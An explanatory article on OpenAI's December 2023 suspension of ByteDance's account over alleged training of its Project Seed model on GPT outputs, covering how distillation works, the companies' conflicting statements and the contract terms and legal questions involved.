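# OpenAI's suspension of ByteDance's account over Project Seed (December 2023)

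## Training one language model on another's answers, and ByteDance's late start

On 15 December 2023, the technology news site The Verge reported, based on internal documents, that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had used OpenAI's models to help build its own language model under the codename Project Seed. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, suspended ByteDance's account the same day.

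A large language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. This stage takes most of the computing power, gives the model most of its knowledge, and produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

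People can write those examples, but that is slow and expensive. A stronger model can also write them. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using those answers to develop competing models.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. When the teacher is a commercial chatbot, the developer collects prompts written by users or generated by a model, sends them to the teacher through the API, and stores each prompt with its answer. Given a prompt, the student assigns a probability to each token of the stored answer in turn, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to raise those probabilities. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p over the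 tokens of the answer, where p is the probability the student gave to each token. After training on many such pairs, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the original method, which compressed a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that needed less computation to run. The small model, called the student, was trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities, including those for wrong answers. For example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to "carrot". These ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not.

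Because the probabilities of wrong answers are often too small to affect training, Hinton and colleagues flattened them first. A network gives each option i a raw score z_i, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so that unlikely options count for more. The student learns to match these flattened probabilities at the same high temperature, then returns to a temperature of 1 after training. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they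 corrected a single setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the teacher produced for images of other digits.

An API customer usually cannot train on a model's next-token probabilities. If a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney, the customer receives only the word "Canberra". Asking the same question many times would reveal some of the spread, but the customer pays for every answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) preferred the word "imitation" for training on a closed model's text, because the imitator cannot see the next-token probabilities, the architecture or the training data. Most people in the industry now say "distillation" for both methods.

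Copying a rival's answers is also only one of the things that a developer can do with them. Four uses are worth keeping apart, because they differ in how much of the rival's model ends up in the new one:

- **Training text.** The rival's sentences themselves become the examples that the new model learns to reproduce.
- **Annotation.** The rival's model labels or rates examples, for instance by choosing the better of two answers, and the developer trains on the labels.
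- **Filtering.** The rival's model reads candidate training data and flags what is wrong or poor. None of its words reach the new model, although its judgement decides what does.
- **Benchmarking.** The developer scores its own model on set tasks, with the rival's model as the comparison or the judge. Nothing enters the training data, but the scores may guide the developer's next decision.

By mid-2023 developers commonly used large models to help human annotators and to find mislabelled data, according to Gudibande and colleagues, who themselves used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge. Annotation can also produce training text, because it can include writing an answer to an example, which the developer may then train on. This overlap matters in the ByteDance case because a company spokesperson described its early use of OpenAI's technology as annotation, as Rogelberg (2024) recounted in *The company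 that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

### What researchers knew in 2023

The best-known demonstration of how cheap the method could be is Stanford University's *Alpaca*, from March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family, and prompted it to produce more like them. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training took three hours on eight high-end chips and cost less than $100.

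Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model 89. The result was surprising for $600, but the test was weak because the judges were few, they had built the model, and the prompts were mostly everyday requests such as writing emails or social media posts. Taori and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their evaluation and reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They also barred commercial use of the model, in part because OpenAI's terms prohibited the development of competitors.

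Two months later Gudibande and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether such results were misleading. They fine-tuned three base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of it came from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT, a website for sharing them. The researchers could therefore gather a large and varied collection without using OpenAI's API. They also built a narrow dataset by asking ChatGPT to write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge drawn from Wikipedia.

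About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitations as equal or better. On tests with right and wrong answers the picture was very different. Training on the broad collection of conversations brought no improvement in factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes made the models worse. The scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself reached 31, show both the failure and the exception to it:

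| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Narrow question-and-answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer matched the first 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones, and GPT-4 showed much the same bias when used as a judge.

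Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation data. Their paper also suggests that a company like ByteDance could gain considerably from OpenAI's outputs if it could afford to pre-train a strong model. When two groups have equally good base models, the researchers wrote, one can easily mimic the other's persona and behaviour and so avoid the cost of annotation. Imitating a single skill also worked well. The researchers tested only simple methods on fairly small models, and did not try using the teacher to rate the student's answers. Later work on models that write out their reasoning showed that distillation can pass on more than style.

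### What other companies did

Model-generated training examples cost far less than human-written ones. In April 2023 Databricks, an American software company, released 15,000 questions and answers written by its own employees. *Databricks releases free data for training AI models for commercial use*, by Nellis and Hu, reported that the company's chief executive put the cost in the millions of dollars. That works out at more than a hundred dollars per example, compared with one cent for Alpaca. Databricks created the dataset because its earlier chatbot, Dolly, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so OpenAI's terms kept it out of commercial products.

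Other companies took the risk. The Information's article *Be Like Microsoft* (2023) described start-ups that paid for GPT-4's answers on one narrow task, such as writing marketing copy for a particular product, and used them to fine-tune a free model like Meta's Llama 2, which then did the task more cheaply. The financial technology company Ramp was among the firms customising cheaper models in this way. The practice technically broke OpenAI's terms, but OpenAI did not seem "too bothered". This kind of imitation, using many examples of a single task, had also worked at Berkeley.

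In March 2023 The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, a prominent AI researcher at Google, had complained to chief executive Sundar Pichai and other senior managers about the training of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies* quoted a passage from the report saying Devlin believed that the Bard team was "relying heavily" on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. He reportedly warned that this would violate OpenAI's terms and make Bard's answers too similar to ChatGPT's. He left for OpenAI in January 2023 but later returned to his old job at Google, Victor and Efrati reported in *AI Boomerang* (2023).

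Google's spokesperson, Chris Pappas, told The Verge, "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." Pappas declined to answer when Hollister asked whether Google had used such data in the past, according to *Google denies Bard was trained with ChatGPT data*. One of The Information's sources had said that Google stopped after Devlin's warnings, so the denial and the allegation could both be true. Hollister called the claim "thirdhand", and no document has come out that settles it.

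Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had once led a large speech recognition team, commented publicly on the dispute in *When One Machine Learning Model Learns From Another* (2023). He recalled rumours, never proved or disproved, that a competitor had run recordings through his team's system, tidied up the transcripts and trained on them. He considered the technique useful and expected it to become more common. He drew an uncomfortable lesson for business, that a market leader's effort in collecting its own data is a weak defence if its product generates data that helps rivals catch up. He also asked whether OpenAI's terms bind a company that never agreed to them and only scrapes what users have posted on ShareGPT. That question did not apply to ByteDance, which was an API customer.

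### ByteDance's late start

ByteDance's late start on language models gave it more reason than most companies to look for a shortcut. At a company-wide meeting on 30 January 2024, about six weeks after the suspension, chief executive Liang Rubo told employees that GPT, OpenAI's line of language models, had not come up in ByteDance's half-yearly technology reviews until 2023, although OpenAI had released the first version in 2018. The companies with better models had created them between 2018 and 2021, he said, according to Ye (2024), in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption*. Liang also complained that ByteDance was taking six months on projects that would take a start-up one. He may have exaggerated how far behind the company was to make employees work faster, but he gave much the same account a year later, as Yicai Global reported in *ByteDance’s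 Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*.

Project Seed was ByteDance's attempt to catch up. The research team that now carries the name gives 2023 as its founding year in its profile on the code-sharing site GitHub (ByteDance Seed, 2025). TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) reports that Zhu Wenjia was leading the team by February 2025, when Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of Google DeepMind, joined to head its foundational research. Several technical leaders who had reported to Zhu then began reporting to Wu.

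By June 2023 a small group of ByteDance employees was testing a chatbot inside Feishu, the company's workplace messaging software, the South China Morning Post reported. The head of the chatbot project told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that the product was not yet mature and that "a big gap" separated it from overseas rivals built on leading models. Li (2023) recounted these remarks in an article of 9 December, six days before The Verge's report.

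ByteDance opened Doubao, its chatbot for the Chinese market, for testing by invitation in mid-August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s subsidiary tests its AI robot Doubao* (2023). PYMNTS's *ByteDance and Baidu Release AI Chatbots to Public After Regulatory Approval* reports that ByteDance released Doubao to the public on 31 August, after regulators approved it, and that Baidu, the Chinese search company, released its own chatbot, Ernie, the same day. Baidu claimed that Ernie was as good as GPT-4, according to Lim's *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (2024). But by May 2024 Doubao had overtaken Ernie in popularity, according to Zhang's *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (2024).

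## What The Verge reported and how the three companies answered

Alex Heath of The Verge published his report in the site's newsletter, Command Line, on Friday 15 December 2023, three and a half months after Doubao opened to the public. Heath wrote that ByteDance had been training a competing model on text generated by GPT, in violation of its developer licences from OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account the same day. Microsoft gave a general reply, and ByteDance made several statements to the press over the following days.

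ByteDance rejected the accusation but admitted that its engineers had used GPT's outputs early in 2023 and were still using GPT to test models in December. The remaining dispute was over how much GPT text had gone into Project Seed, when the practice stopped, and whether it broke the terms.

### Heath's evidence

The Verge's broadest claim was that, according to internal ByteDance documents, the company had relied on OpenAI's API "during nearly every phase of development" of Project Seed, as quoted by He in CNN's *TikTok parent ByteDance says it’s using OpenAI technology to test its own*. These phases included training and evaluation, according to AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*. In its summary of the report, the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart wrote that ByteDance used the API more heavily in the project's early stages.

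Heath also reported that a few months before December, ByteDance had ordered the team to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of model development. The order came around when the company released Doubao, which would put it in about August 2023.

Heath had also seen messages on Lark, ByteDance's messaging platform, in which employees discussed hiding their use of GPT through "data desensitization". The term normally means masking personal or commercially sensitive details in a dataset. The messages are good evidence that some employees knew their use of GPT could get the company into trouble, but weaker evidence of what they went on to do or whether senior managers approved.

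Heath also reported that Project Seed's staff regularly reached the maximum that their API access allowed. Neither AI Business nor Machine Heart gives a figure for that maximum. Providers limit how much each customer can send in a given period, and these limits vary widely, so a team that regularly reaches its limit may still be a small user by the provider's standards.

The South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance with service* and Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) described the basis of the report more loosely, referring to internal sources. The documents and messages have not become public, so outsiders depend on Heath's reading of them, except where ByteDance's statements confirm it.

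### OpenAI's suspension and Microsoft's reply

After the report appeared, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix sent Heath a statement, which Heath published in The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance’s account after it used GPT to train its own*. Felix called ByteDance's use of the API "minimal" but confirmed that OpenAI had suspended the account while it investigated further. Felix said OpenAI would ask for changes or terminate the account if it found that ByteDance had not followed its usage policies.

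OpenAI therefore suspended the account as a precaution, without having found that ByteDance had broken the rules. Felix even left open the possibility that ByteDance could keep its account after breaking them if it changed what it was doing. Still, OpenAI had acted within a day of a press report, although it had shown little concern that year about start-ups fine-tuning cheaper models on GPT-4's answers. ByteDance was a far larger potential competitor, and the accusation was now public.

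Heath reported that most of ByteDance's GPT use ran through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own contract. The suspension applied to ByteDance's account with OpenAI, so it did not cut off access through Azure. Heath asked Microsoft whether it would suspend ByteDance's access as well.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw answered in general terms, in a statement that Machine Heart reproduced. He said that customers must apply to Microsoft for access to the Azure OpenAI Service, and that Microsoft sets standards for its use and has processes for detecting abuse and cutting off companies that violate its guidelines. He did not announce a suspension or an investigation of ByteDance.

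### ByteDance's statements

ByteDance first responded to The Verge's report through a spokesperson, Jodi Seth, who said that Microsoft had authorised the company to use the GPT API. Seth said that ByteDance had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in Project Seed's development and had removed it from its training data around the middle of 2023. Seth added that the company now used GPT for products outside China and its own model for Doubao.

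On Sunday 17 December ByteDance gave fuller explanations to the South China Morning Post and Machine Heart. It now described the early work as an experiment by a small group of engineers, which the company had stopped in April. It told Machine Heart that it was in contact with OpenAI to clear up misunderstandings caused by the press reports, and would carry out another comprehensive review in the coming days. It gave AI Business much the same account, and a spokesperson spoke to CNN on Tuesday 19 December. On the same day OpenAI sent CNN the statement it had already given The Verge.

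The statements overlap a good deal, but they do not admit the same things:

| Outlet | Past use of GPT's outputs | How the past use ended | Use in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge, 15 December | Annotation early in Project Seed | Data removed from the training data in mid-2023 | Products outside China |
| South China Morning Post, 17 December | An experimental model, not meant for public launch | Stopped in April, after a new compliance protocol | Limited benchmarking |
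| Machine Heart, 17 December | Research on a smaller model, tested but never used externally | Stopped after checks on API calls began in April; another inspection in September | API calls subject to checks |
| AI Business, December | A small internal model, never launched | Stopped "immediately" in April; later checks on labelled data | Limited benchmarking; products outside China |
| He for CNN, 19 December | Not described | Rule announced in April; compliance training for engineers | Limited testing; products outside China |

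Only Seth's statement, the earliest, describes GPT-generated data as part of ByteDance's training data for Project Seed. The later statements describe a side project. Journalists may have shortened what ByteDance sent them, so an omission from one article proves little. But three separate accounts show the same change, including Machine Heart's, which set out ByteDance's explanation point by point. None of the accounts includes a reply from ByteDance about the Lark messages.

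Seth's word "annotation" also leaves unclear whether GPT only rated answers or wrote them itself. Seth said ByteDance had removed the data from its training set, so the set must have included GPT's outputs in some form. Seth did not say in the statement how many examples were involved or whether ByteDance retrained any model after removing them.

ByteDance told Machine Heart that in September it sampled batches of its training data and measured how similar they were to GPT's outputs, to stop annotators from using GPT privately. This was a sensible precaution, since people who are paid to write answers have an incentive to let a chatbot write them. Such a check can catch text that closely resembles GPT's, but it is of little use if an annotator only asks GPT which of two answers is better and records the choice, because that leaves no text to compare. ByteDance did not disclose how much data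 it sampled or what it found.

The Verge and ByteDance hardly disagreed about the facts of the benchmarking. The Verge reported that ByteDance used the API to evaluate its model, and ByteDance agreed that its engineers still used GPT "to a very limited extent" for this purpose, alongside other companies' models. Whether the contracts allowed the benchmarking or the annotation is a separate question.

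### April, mid-2023 or "a few months ago"

The dates can fit together. ByteDance said that in April it began checking how engineers used the GPT API and barred GPT-generated text from its training data. Around the middle of the year, it removed the GPT data that was already there. The Verge reported that at about the time of Doubao's release in August, ByteDance ordered the team to stop using GPT text at any stage. In September, the company inspected the data again. On this reading, each side described different steps of one process, and the September inspection may have been how ByteDance enforced the order that Heath saw.

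The order does not seem to be the April rule itself. April was eight months before the report, which is a long time to call "a few months", and Doubao did not open for testing until August. If there were two instructions, the second could have been a simple reminder before a product launch, when a company's lawyers pay closer attention, or a response to some employees ignoring the first.

If engineers had used GPT's outputs only in a small experiment that ended in April, as ByteDance said, it is also unclear why the company had to remove GPT data from its training data months later. The experiment may have been an early part of Project Seed, or its data may have ended up in a collection that other models used. Either explanation would reconcile the statements, but would also mean that the early use was more significant than "a small experimental model" suggests.

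Most likely, ByteDance banned the practice in April but did not end it until late summer. That would fit both the April rule and The Verge's report of a later order, but it would contradict ByteDance's assurance to AI Business that the practice had stopped "immediately". No public evidence rules out ByteDance's version. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, from August 2026, also describes an April rule followed by a later review, but it follows the company's 2023 explanation so closely that it adds little independent support.

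### How "minimal" use could reach its limits

Felix's description of ByteDance's use as "minimal" seems to contradict the report that staff kept reaching their API limits. The simplest explanation is that Felix, who referred to "our API" and did not mention Azure, meant only ByteDance's direct account with OpenAI. If most of the use ran through Microsoft, as Heath reported, staff could have reached their limits there while the direct account was barely used. Felix may also have meant that ByteDance's use was small compared with that of OpenAI's other customers.

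Figures from a few months later support the first explanation. The Information reported in 2024, citing someone who had seen internal financial documents, that TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models as of March. That was close to a quarter of the roughly $83 million a month Microsoft then earned from reselling the models. This spending was not minimal, and it is unlikely to have grown from nothing in the three months after December, though it may have risen sharply.

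Such a large bill is consistent with ByteDance's statement that it used GPT to power products outside China, where a single popular feature can generate millions of requests. It does not show that the company was still training on GPT's outputs. A low bill would not have ruled that out either, because training data costs little by comparison. Stanford researchers paid about one cent per example for Alpaca's training data in early 2023. At that price, a million examples would have cost about $10,000, or one two-thousandth of TikTok's monthly bill. Even if a stronger model had cost a hundred times as much, the total would have been only a twentieth of the bill.

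For the same reason, OpenAI's description of the use as minimal is little evidence of what ByteDance did with the answers. Finding out would require seeing the prompts ByteDance sent and comparing the answers with ByteDance's training data. OpenAI could look for suspicious patterns in its own records of the direct account, but Microsoft ran the service that handled most of the traffic, and only ByteDance held the training data.

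### The outcome of the investigation

OpenAI appears never to have published the result of its investigation, and as of December 2026 there is no public announcement that it restored ByteDance's account or closed it permanently. Seven months after the suspension, Roth mentioned the case in the Verge article *TikTok is one of Microsoft’s biggest AI cloud computing customers* but did not report an outcome. As far as is known, ByteDance has not published the results of the review it promised in December 2023 either. The two companies may have settled the matter privately, or OpenAI may have dropped it.

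Microsoft's position is clearer, because it kept ByteDance as a customer. TikTok's payments in March 2024 came three months after the suspension. Ford and Hawkins, in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, reported for Bloomberg in June 2026 that ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, mostly for OpenAI's models, and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told sales staff at an internal meeting in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue in China had grown 400% in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, which included the suspension.

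Microsoft could choose differently from OpenAI because their partnership lets Microsoft set its own policies on selling the models in China. It also had a strong commercial reason to keep ByteDance as a customer, though no source shows that this determined its choice. Microsoft uses automated monitoring to help prevent customers from building competing products with its AI models, but people familiar with the process told Bloomberg that Chinese customers faced no extra scrutiny. It was unclear how ByteDance used the models it bought, and the company did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. People familiar with the Chinese customers' businesses said much of their spending supported expansion abroad, which again fits what ByteDance said in 2023.

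In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Azure, mainly for OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. The proposed deal angered OpenAI, which had complained to Microsoft in the preceding months that Chinese companies were distilling its models. But The Information did not report that ByteDance was one of those companies, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). US lawmakers asked Microsoft for a briefing on the talks, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

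## What the contracts forbade, and whether such a ban can bind

ByteDance used GPT under OpenAI's terms for its direct account and under Microsoft's terms for the larger share of its use, which ran through Azure. Both companies barred customers from using a model's answers to build a rival, but they worded the ban differently. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts. If ByteDance did, its obligations may have been different, but no such contract has become public.

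### OpenAI's clause in 2023

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* of 14 March 2023 applied to the API as well as ChatGPT. They barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", with no exceptions. The ban was older than this version. Stanford's researchers had cited it on 13 March, when they released Alpaca.

The version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) dated 28 August covered businesses and developers, including API customers. Section 2(e) barred them from using output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", with two exceptions. Customers could use output to develop models, such as spam filters, that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models. They could also use it to fine-tune models that OpenAI itself provided. OpenAI's next *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November,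 kept section 2(e) word for word.

A court would normally judge each act by the contract in force at the time. ByteDance dated its annotation and its experimental model to early 2023, which puts them under the March terms or the version before. The March terms would also cover any training on GPT text between April and late August. The August terms would apply if engineers kept training on GPT's answers after the stop order that The Verge reported. The November terms cover the benchmarking that ByteDance acknowledged in December.

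Under section 3.1 of the Business Terms, the customer owned all output, and OpenAI transferred to the customer any rights it might have had. In March this transfer had been conditional on the customer complying with the terms, but OpenAI had dropped that condition by August. A customer could therefore own a sentence that GPT had written and still break the contract by training a competing model on it. OpenAI could sue that customer for breach of contract, but could hardly sue for copyright infringement after transferring any copyright it had.

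The March terms also limited use to countries that OpenAI supported, which did not include mainland China. ByteDance did not say where the engineers who used GPT for Project Seed were working. If they sent prompts from mainland China through the direct account, they broke the terms whatever they did with the answers.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI's statement on the suspension referred to its usage policies, which appear not to have contained the ban on competing models. Both the March terms and the Business Terms list that ban and compliance with the usage policies as separate restrictions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, surveyed the usage policies that OpenAI published in January 2024. They list rules on matters such as illegal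 activity, impersonation and academic dishonesty, but none on competing models. For that ban they cite the Terms of Use. OpenAI's spokesperson probably meant the company's rules in general.

The distinction matters because of section 8.2 of the Business Terms. To terminate the contract for a material breach, OpenAI had to give written notice and allow 30 days to put the breach right. It could suspend an account sooner, but only on certain grounds:

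- the law required it;
- there was a security risk or another "credible risk of harm or liability" to OpenAI, its services or others;
- the customer had committed repeated or material violations of OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI defined those policies as separate documents, so a breach of section 2(e) was not in itself a ground for suspension. OpenAI could still have argued that a large rival training on its outputs posed a credible risk of harm. It also had to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and offer a chance to resolve the issue before suspending the account. It is not public whether OpenAI did so in the few hours between the report and the suspension.

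The March terms had allowed suspension for any failure to comply. OpenAI restored that power in its Services Agreement of May 2025, which lets it suspend a customer for violating either the agreement or the policies. The new agreement also kept the ban and its two exceptions.

OpenAI could also have claimed damages. Section 11 of the Business Terms generally ruled out claims for lost profits, except when a customer broke the restrictions in section 2. But it capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, which would have been a small amount if ByteDance's direct use was as limited as OpenAI said. The cap did not apply to wilful misconduct, so the reported messages about disguising the use of GPT could have mattered. The March terms capped only OpenAI's own liability, so a claim over the work done in early 2023 might have been worth more.

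Section 13 required the companies to try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days and then take it to binding arbitration before a single arbitrator. Either company could still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". Arbitration hearings are not normally public, so a claim against ByteDance could have started and ended without outsiders hearing of it.

### Microsoft's terms for Azure

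Microsoft's *Product Terms* (2023) of 1 November barred customers from using its generative AI services, or their output, "directly or indirectly" to create, train or improve "a similar or competing product or service". The *Product Terms* (2024) of 16 January have the same wording, and their list of changes shows no amendment to it in between, so this was the standard text in December 2023. Microsoft's consumer agreement contains a similar ban but does not govern Azure.

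Microsoft's clause was broader than OpenAI's. It covered products similar to Microsoft's even if they did not compete with them, and it covered improving a product as well as creating one. The only exception allowed customers to fine-tune models for their own use within Azure's AI services, as far as their registration form expressly permitted.

The same wording may not have applied in early 2023. Microsoft revised its terms for OpenAI's models several times that year. In October, Briggs (2023) warned customers in *Online Product Terms Add Generative AI Language* that Microsoft's statements on generative AI "appear contradictory". Microsoft generally fixed the terms for the length of a subscription, so the text that bound ByteDance could depend on when it signed up or renewed.

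The registration form also bears on ByteDance's defence that Microsoft had authorised it to use GPT. Azure customers could use OpenAI's models only for the purposes specified in the form, so approval to put GPT in a product outside China would not have covered training a rival model. ByteDance's form is not public, but Microsoft has it. Microsoft could require a customer to confirm within ten business days that its information was still accurate, and could suspend access without notice if the customer broke these conditions. If Microsoft believed that ByteDance had broken them, it had clearer grounds than OpenAI to act quickly.

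Microsoft has since narrowed the ban. Under the 2026 wording in its *For Online Services* terms, customers may not generate output "for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data" for AI with substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service. Microsoft makes an exception for some models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A customer that generated answers for a product and only later decided to train on them would have a better defence than in 2023. But Microsoft also added a general rule against using its online services "to replicate product functionality", which could cover some of those cases.

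### Four uses under the clauses

The table applies the standard wording of each contract to the uses that The Verge alleged or ByteDance admitted.

| Use of GPT's output | OpenAI's terms | Microsoft's terms, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the training data of a chatbot model | Breach, if the model "competes" | Breach |
| Annotation used to train such a model | Breach, if the model "competes" | Breach |
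| An experimental model, never launched | Unclear | Probably a breach if it helped a later product |
| Benchmarking | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Training a chatbot on GPT's answers plainly uses them to develop a model. ByteDance's best argument would be that Doubao did not compete with OpenAI, because ByteDance offered it in China, where OpenAI did not offer its services. This argument is weak because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to Chinese companies, and ByteDance could replace GPT with its own model in its products abroad. The argument fails anyway under Microsoft's terms, since a chatbot model is at least similar to GPT.

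**Annotation.** OpenAI defined output as whatever a customer receives in response to its input, so the clause covered a one-word verdict on which of two answers is better as well as an essay. If ByteDance trained its chatbot on such verdicts, it used output to develop the chatbot. The clause is harder to apply if a developer uses GPT's ratings to train an internal classifier, then uses the classifier to remove poor examples from the chatbot's training data. From August, OpenAI expressly allowed customers to develop such a classifier, and its clause did not mention indirect use, although Microsoft's did.

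OpenAI's clause applies when a customer "develops" a model, so it could cover ByteDance's experimental model before any launch. But the model must also "compete", and a small model that nobody outside the company can use does not compete with anything. The August exception for classifiers suggests that OpenAI read the clause more broadly, because it would not have needed to exempt classifiers that customers keep to themselves if unreleased models never counted as competing. However, ByteDance said its experiment had ended in April, before the exception existed, and California law, which governs the contract, resolves any remaining uncertainty in the text against OpenAI, which drafted it. ByteDance would have a reasonable defence if the model really was a side project, but a much weaker one if the experiment's data or lessons went into Project Seed, as its first statement suggests.

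A strict reader could say that benchmarking a model against GPT uses output to develop it, since testing is ordinarily part of development. But companies can forbid benchmarking explicitly. Henderson and Lemley quote the terms for Aya Expanse, a model from Cohere's research arm, which prohibit generating output for commercial purposes, including to "train, improve, benchmark, enhance" other products. OpenAI did not mention benchmarking in section 2. Microsoft evidently expected competitors to do it, because its terms required any customer with a competing service to waive its own restrictions on benchmark testing. The position changes if the developer uses the scores GPT gives to choose which answers to train on, because GPT is then annotating the training data.

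If The Verge was right that Project Seed's training data included text generated by GPT, ByteDance almost certainly broke the standard terms. Its admission that it used GPT for annotation early in the project also suggests a breach. Only its use of GPT for benchmarking supports its claim of compliance without a favourable reading of "compete".

### Whether the ban would hold up in court

Breaking a contract has legal consequences only if a court or arbitrator will enforce it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many AI companies' terms are enforceable, and expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. They found that by December 2024 companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

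The first difficulty is that OpenAI probably has no copyright in GPT's answers. The US Copyright Office's guidance of March 2023 limits copyright to works with a human author, and treats a prompt much like instructions to a commissioned artist. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in March 2025. If anyone holds rights in an answer, it is more likely the user than OpenAI.

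Without copyright, OpenAI must rely on its contract, which in Henderson and Lemley's view binds only those who agreed to it. A company that merely scrapes posted conversations, as in the case Andrew Ng raised, would therefore be free to train on them.

Federal copyright law may also override the ban. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights equivalent to copyright. ByteDance could argue that a promise not to reuse uncopyrighted text gives OpenAI such a right. American courts disagree on this kind of argument. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of a database of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by a website whose terms barred copying its transcriptions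 of song lyrics, because the claim amounted to a copyright claim.

OpenAI's contract requires court cases to be heard in San Francisco, where a federal judge took a similar view in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). He dismissed X's claims against a company that had copied public posts from the social network, partly because X was trying to control material whose copyright belonged to its users, not X. OpenAI could make a good argument that its case is different, though no court is bound to accept it. Instead of gathering public posts, ByteDance had paid for a private service and accepted limits on what it could do with the results, which looks more like an ordinary bargain.

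ByteDance could also argue that the ban unlawfully restrains competition. California law is unusually strict about contracts that stop people from doing business, and voids many of them outright. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that judges should assess restraints between businesses by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. OpenAI would point out that ByteDance remained free to build a chatbot from any other data. ByteDance would reply that nearly all the leading developers impose the same ban, so a newcomer cannot simply buy training data from another one. Henderson and Lemley quote similar terms from Anthropic, Google and Midjourney.

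None of this would necessarily have excused ByteDance. It was a sophisticated company and a direct customer, and it had admitted using the outputs, so OpenAI's case would have been stronger than most. The main legal risk to that case was preemption. In practice, OpenAI would also have had difficulty proving how much profit it lost because some of its outputs had helped a Chinese chatbot in its early stages.

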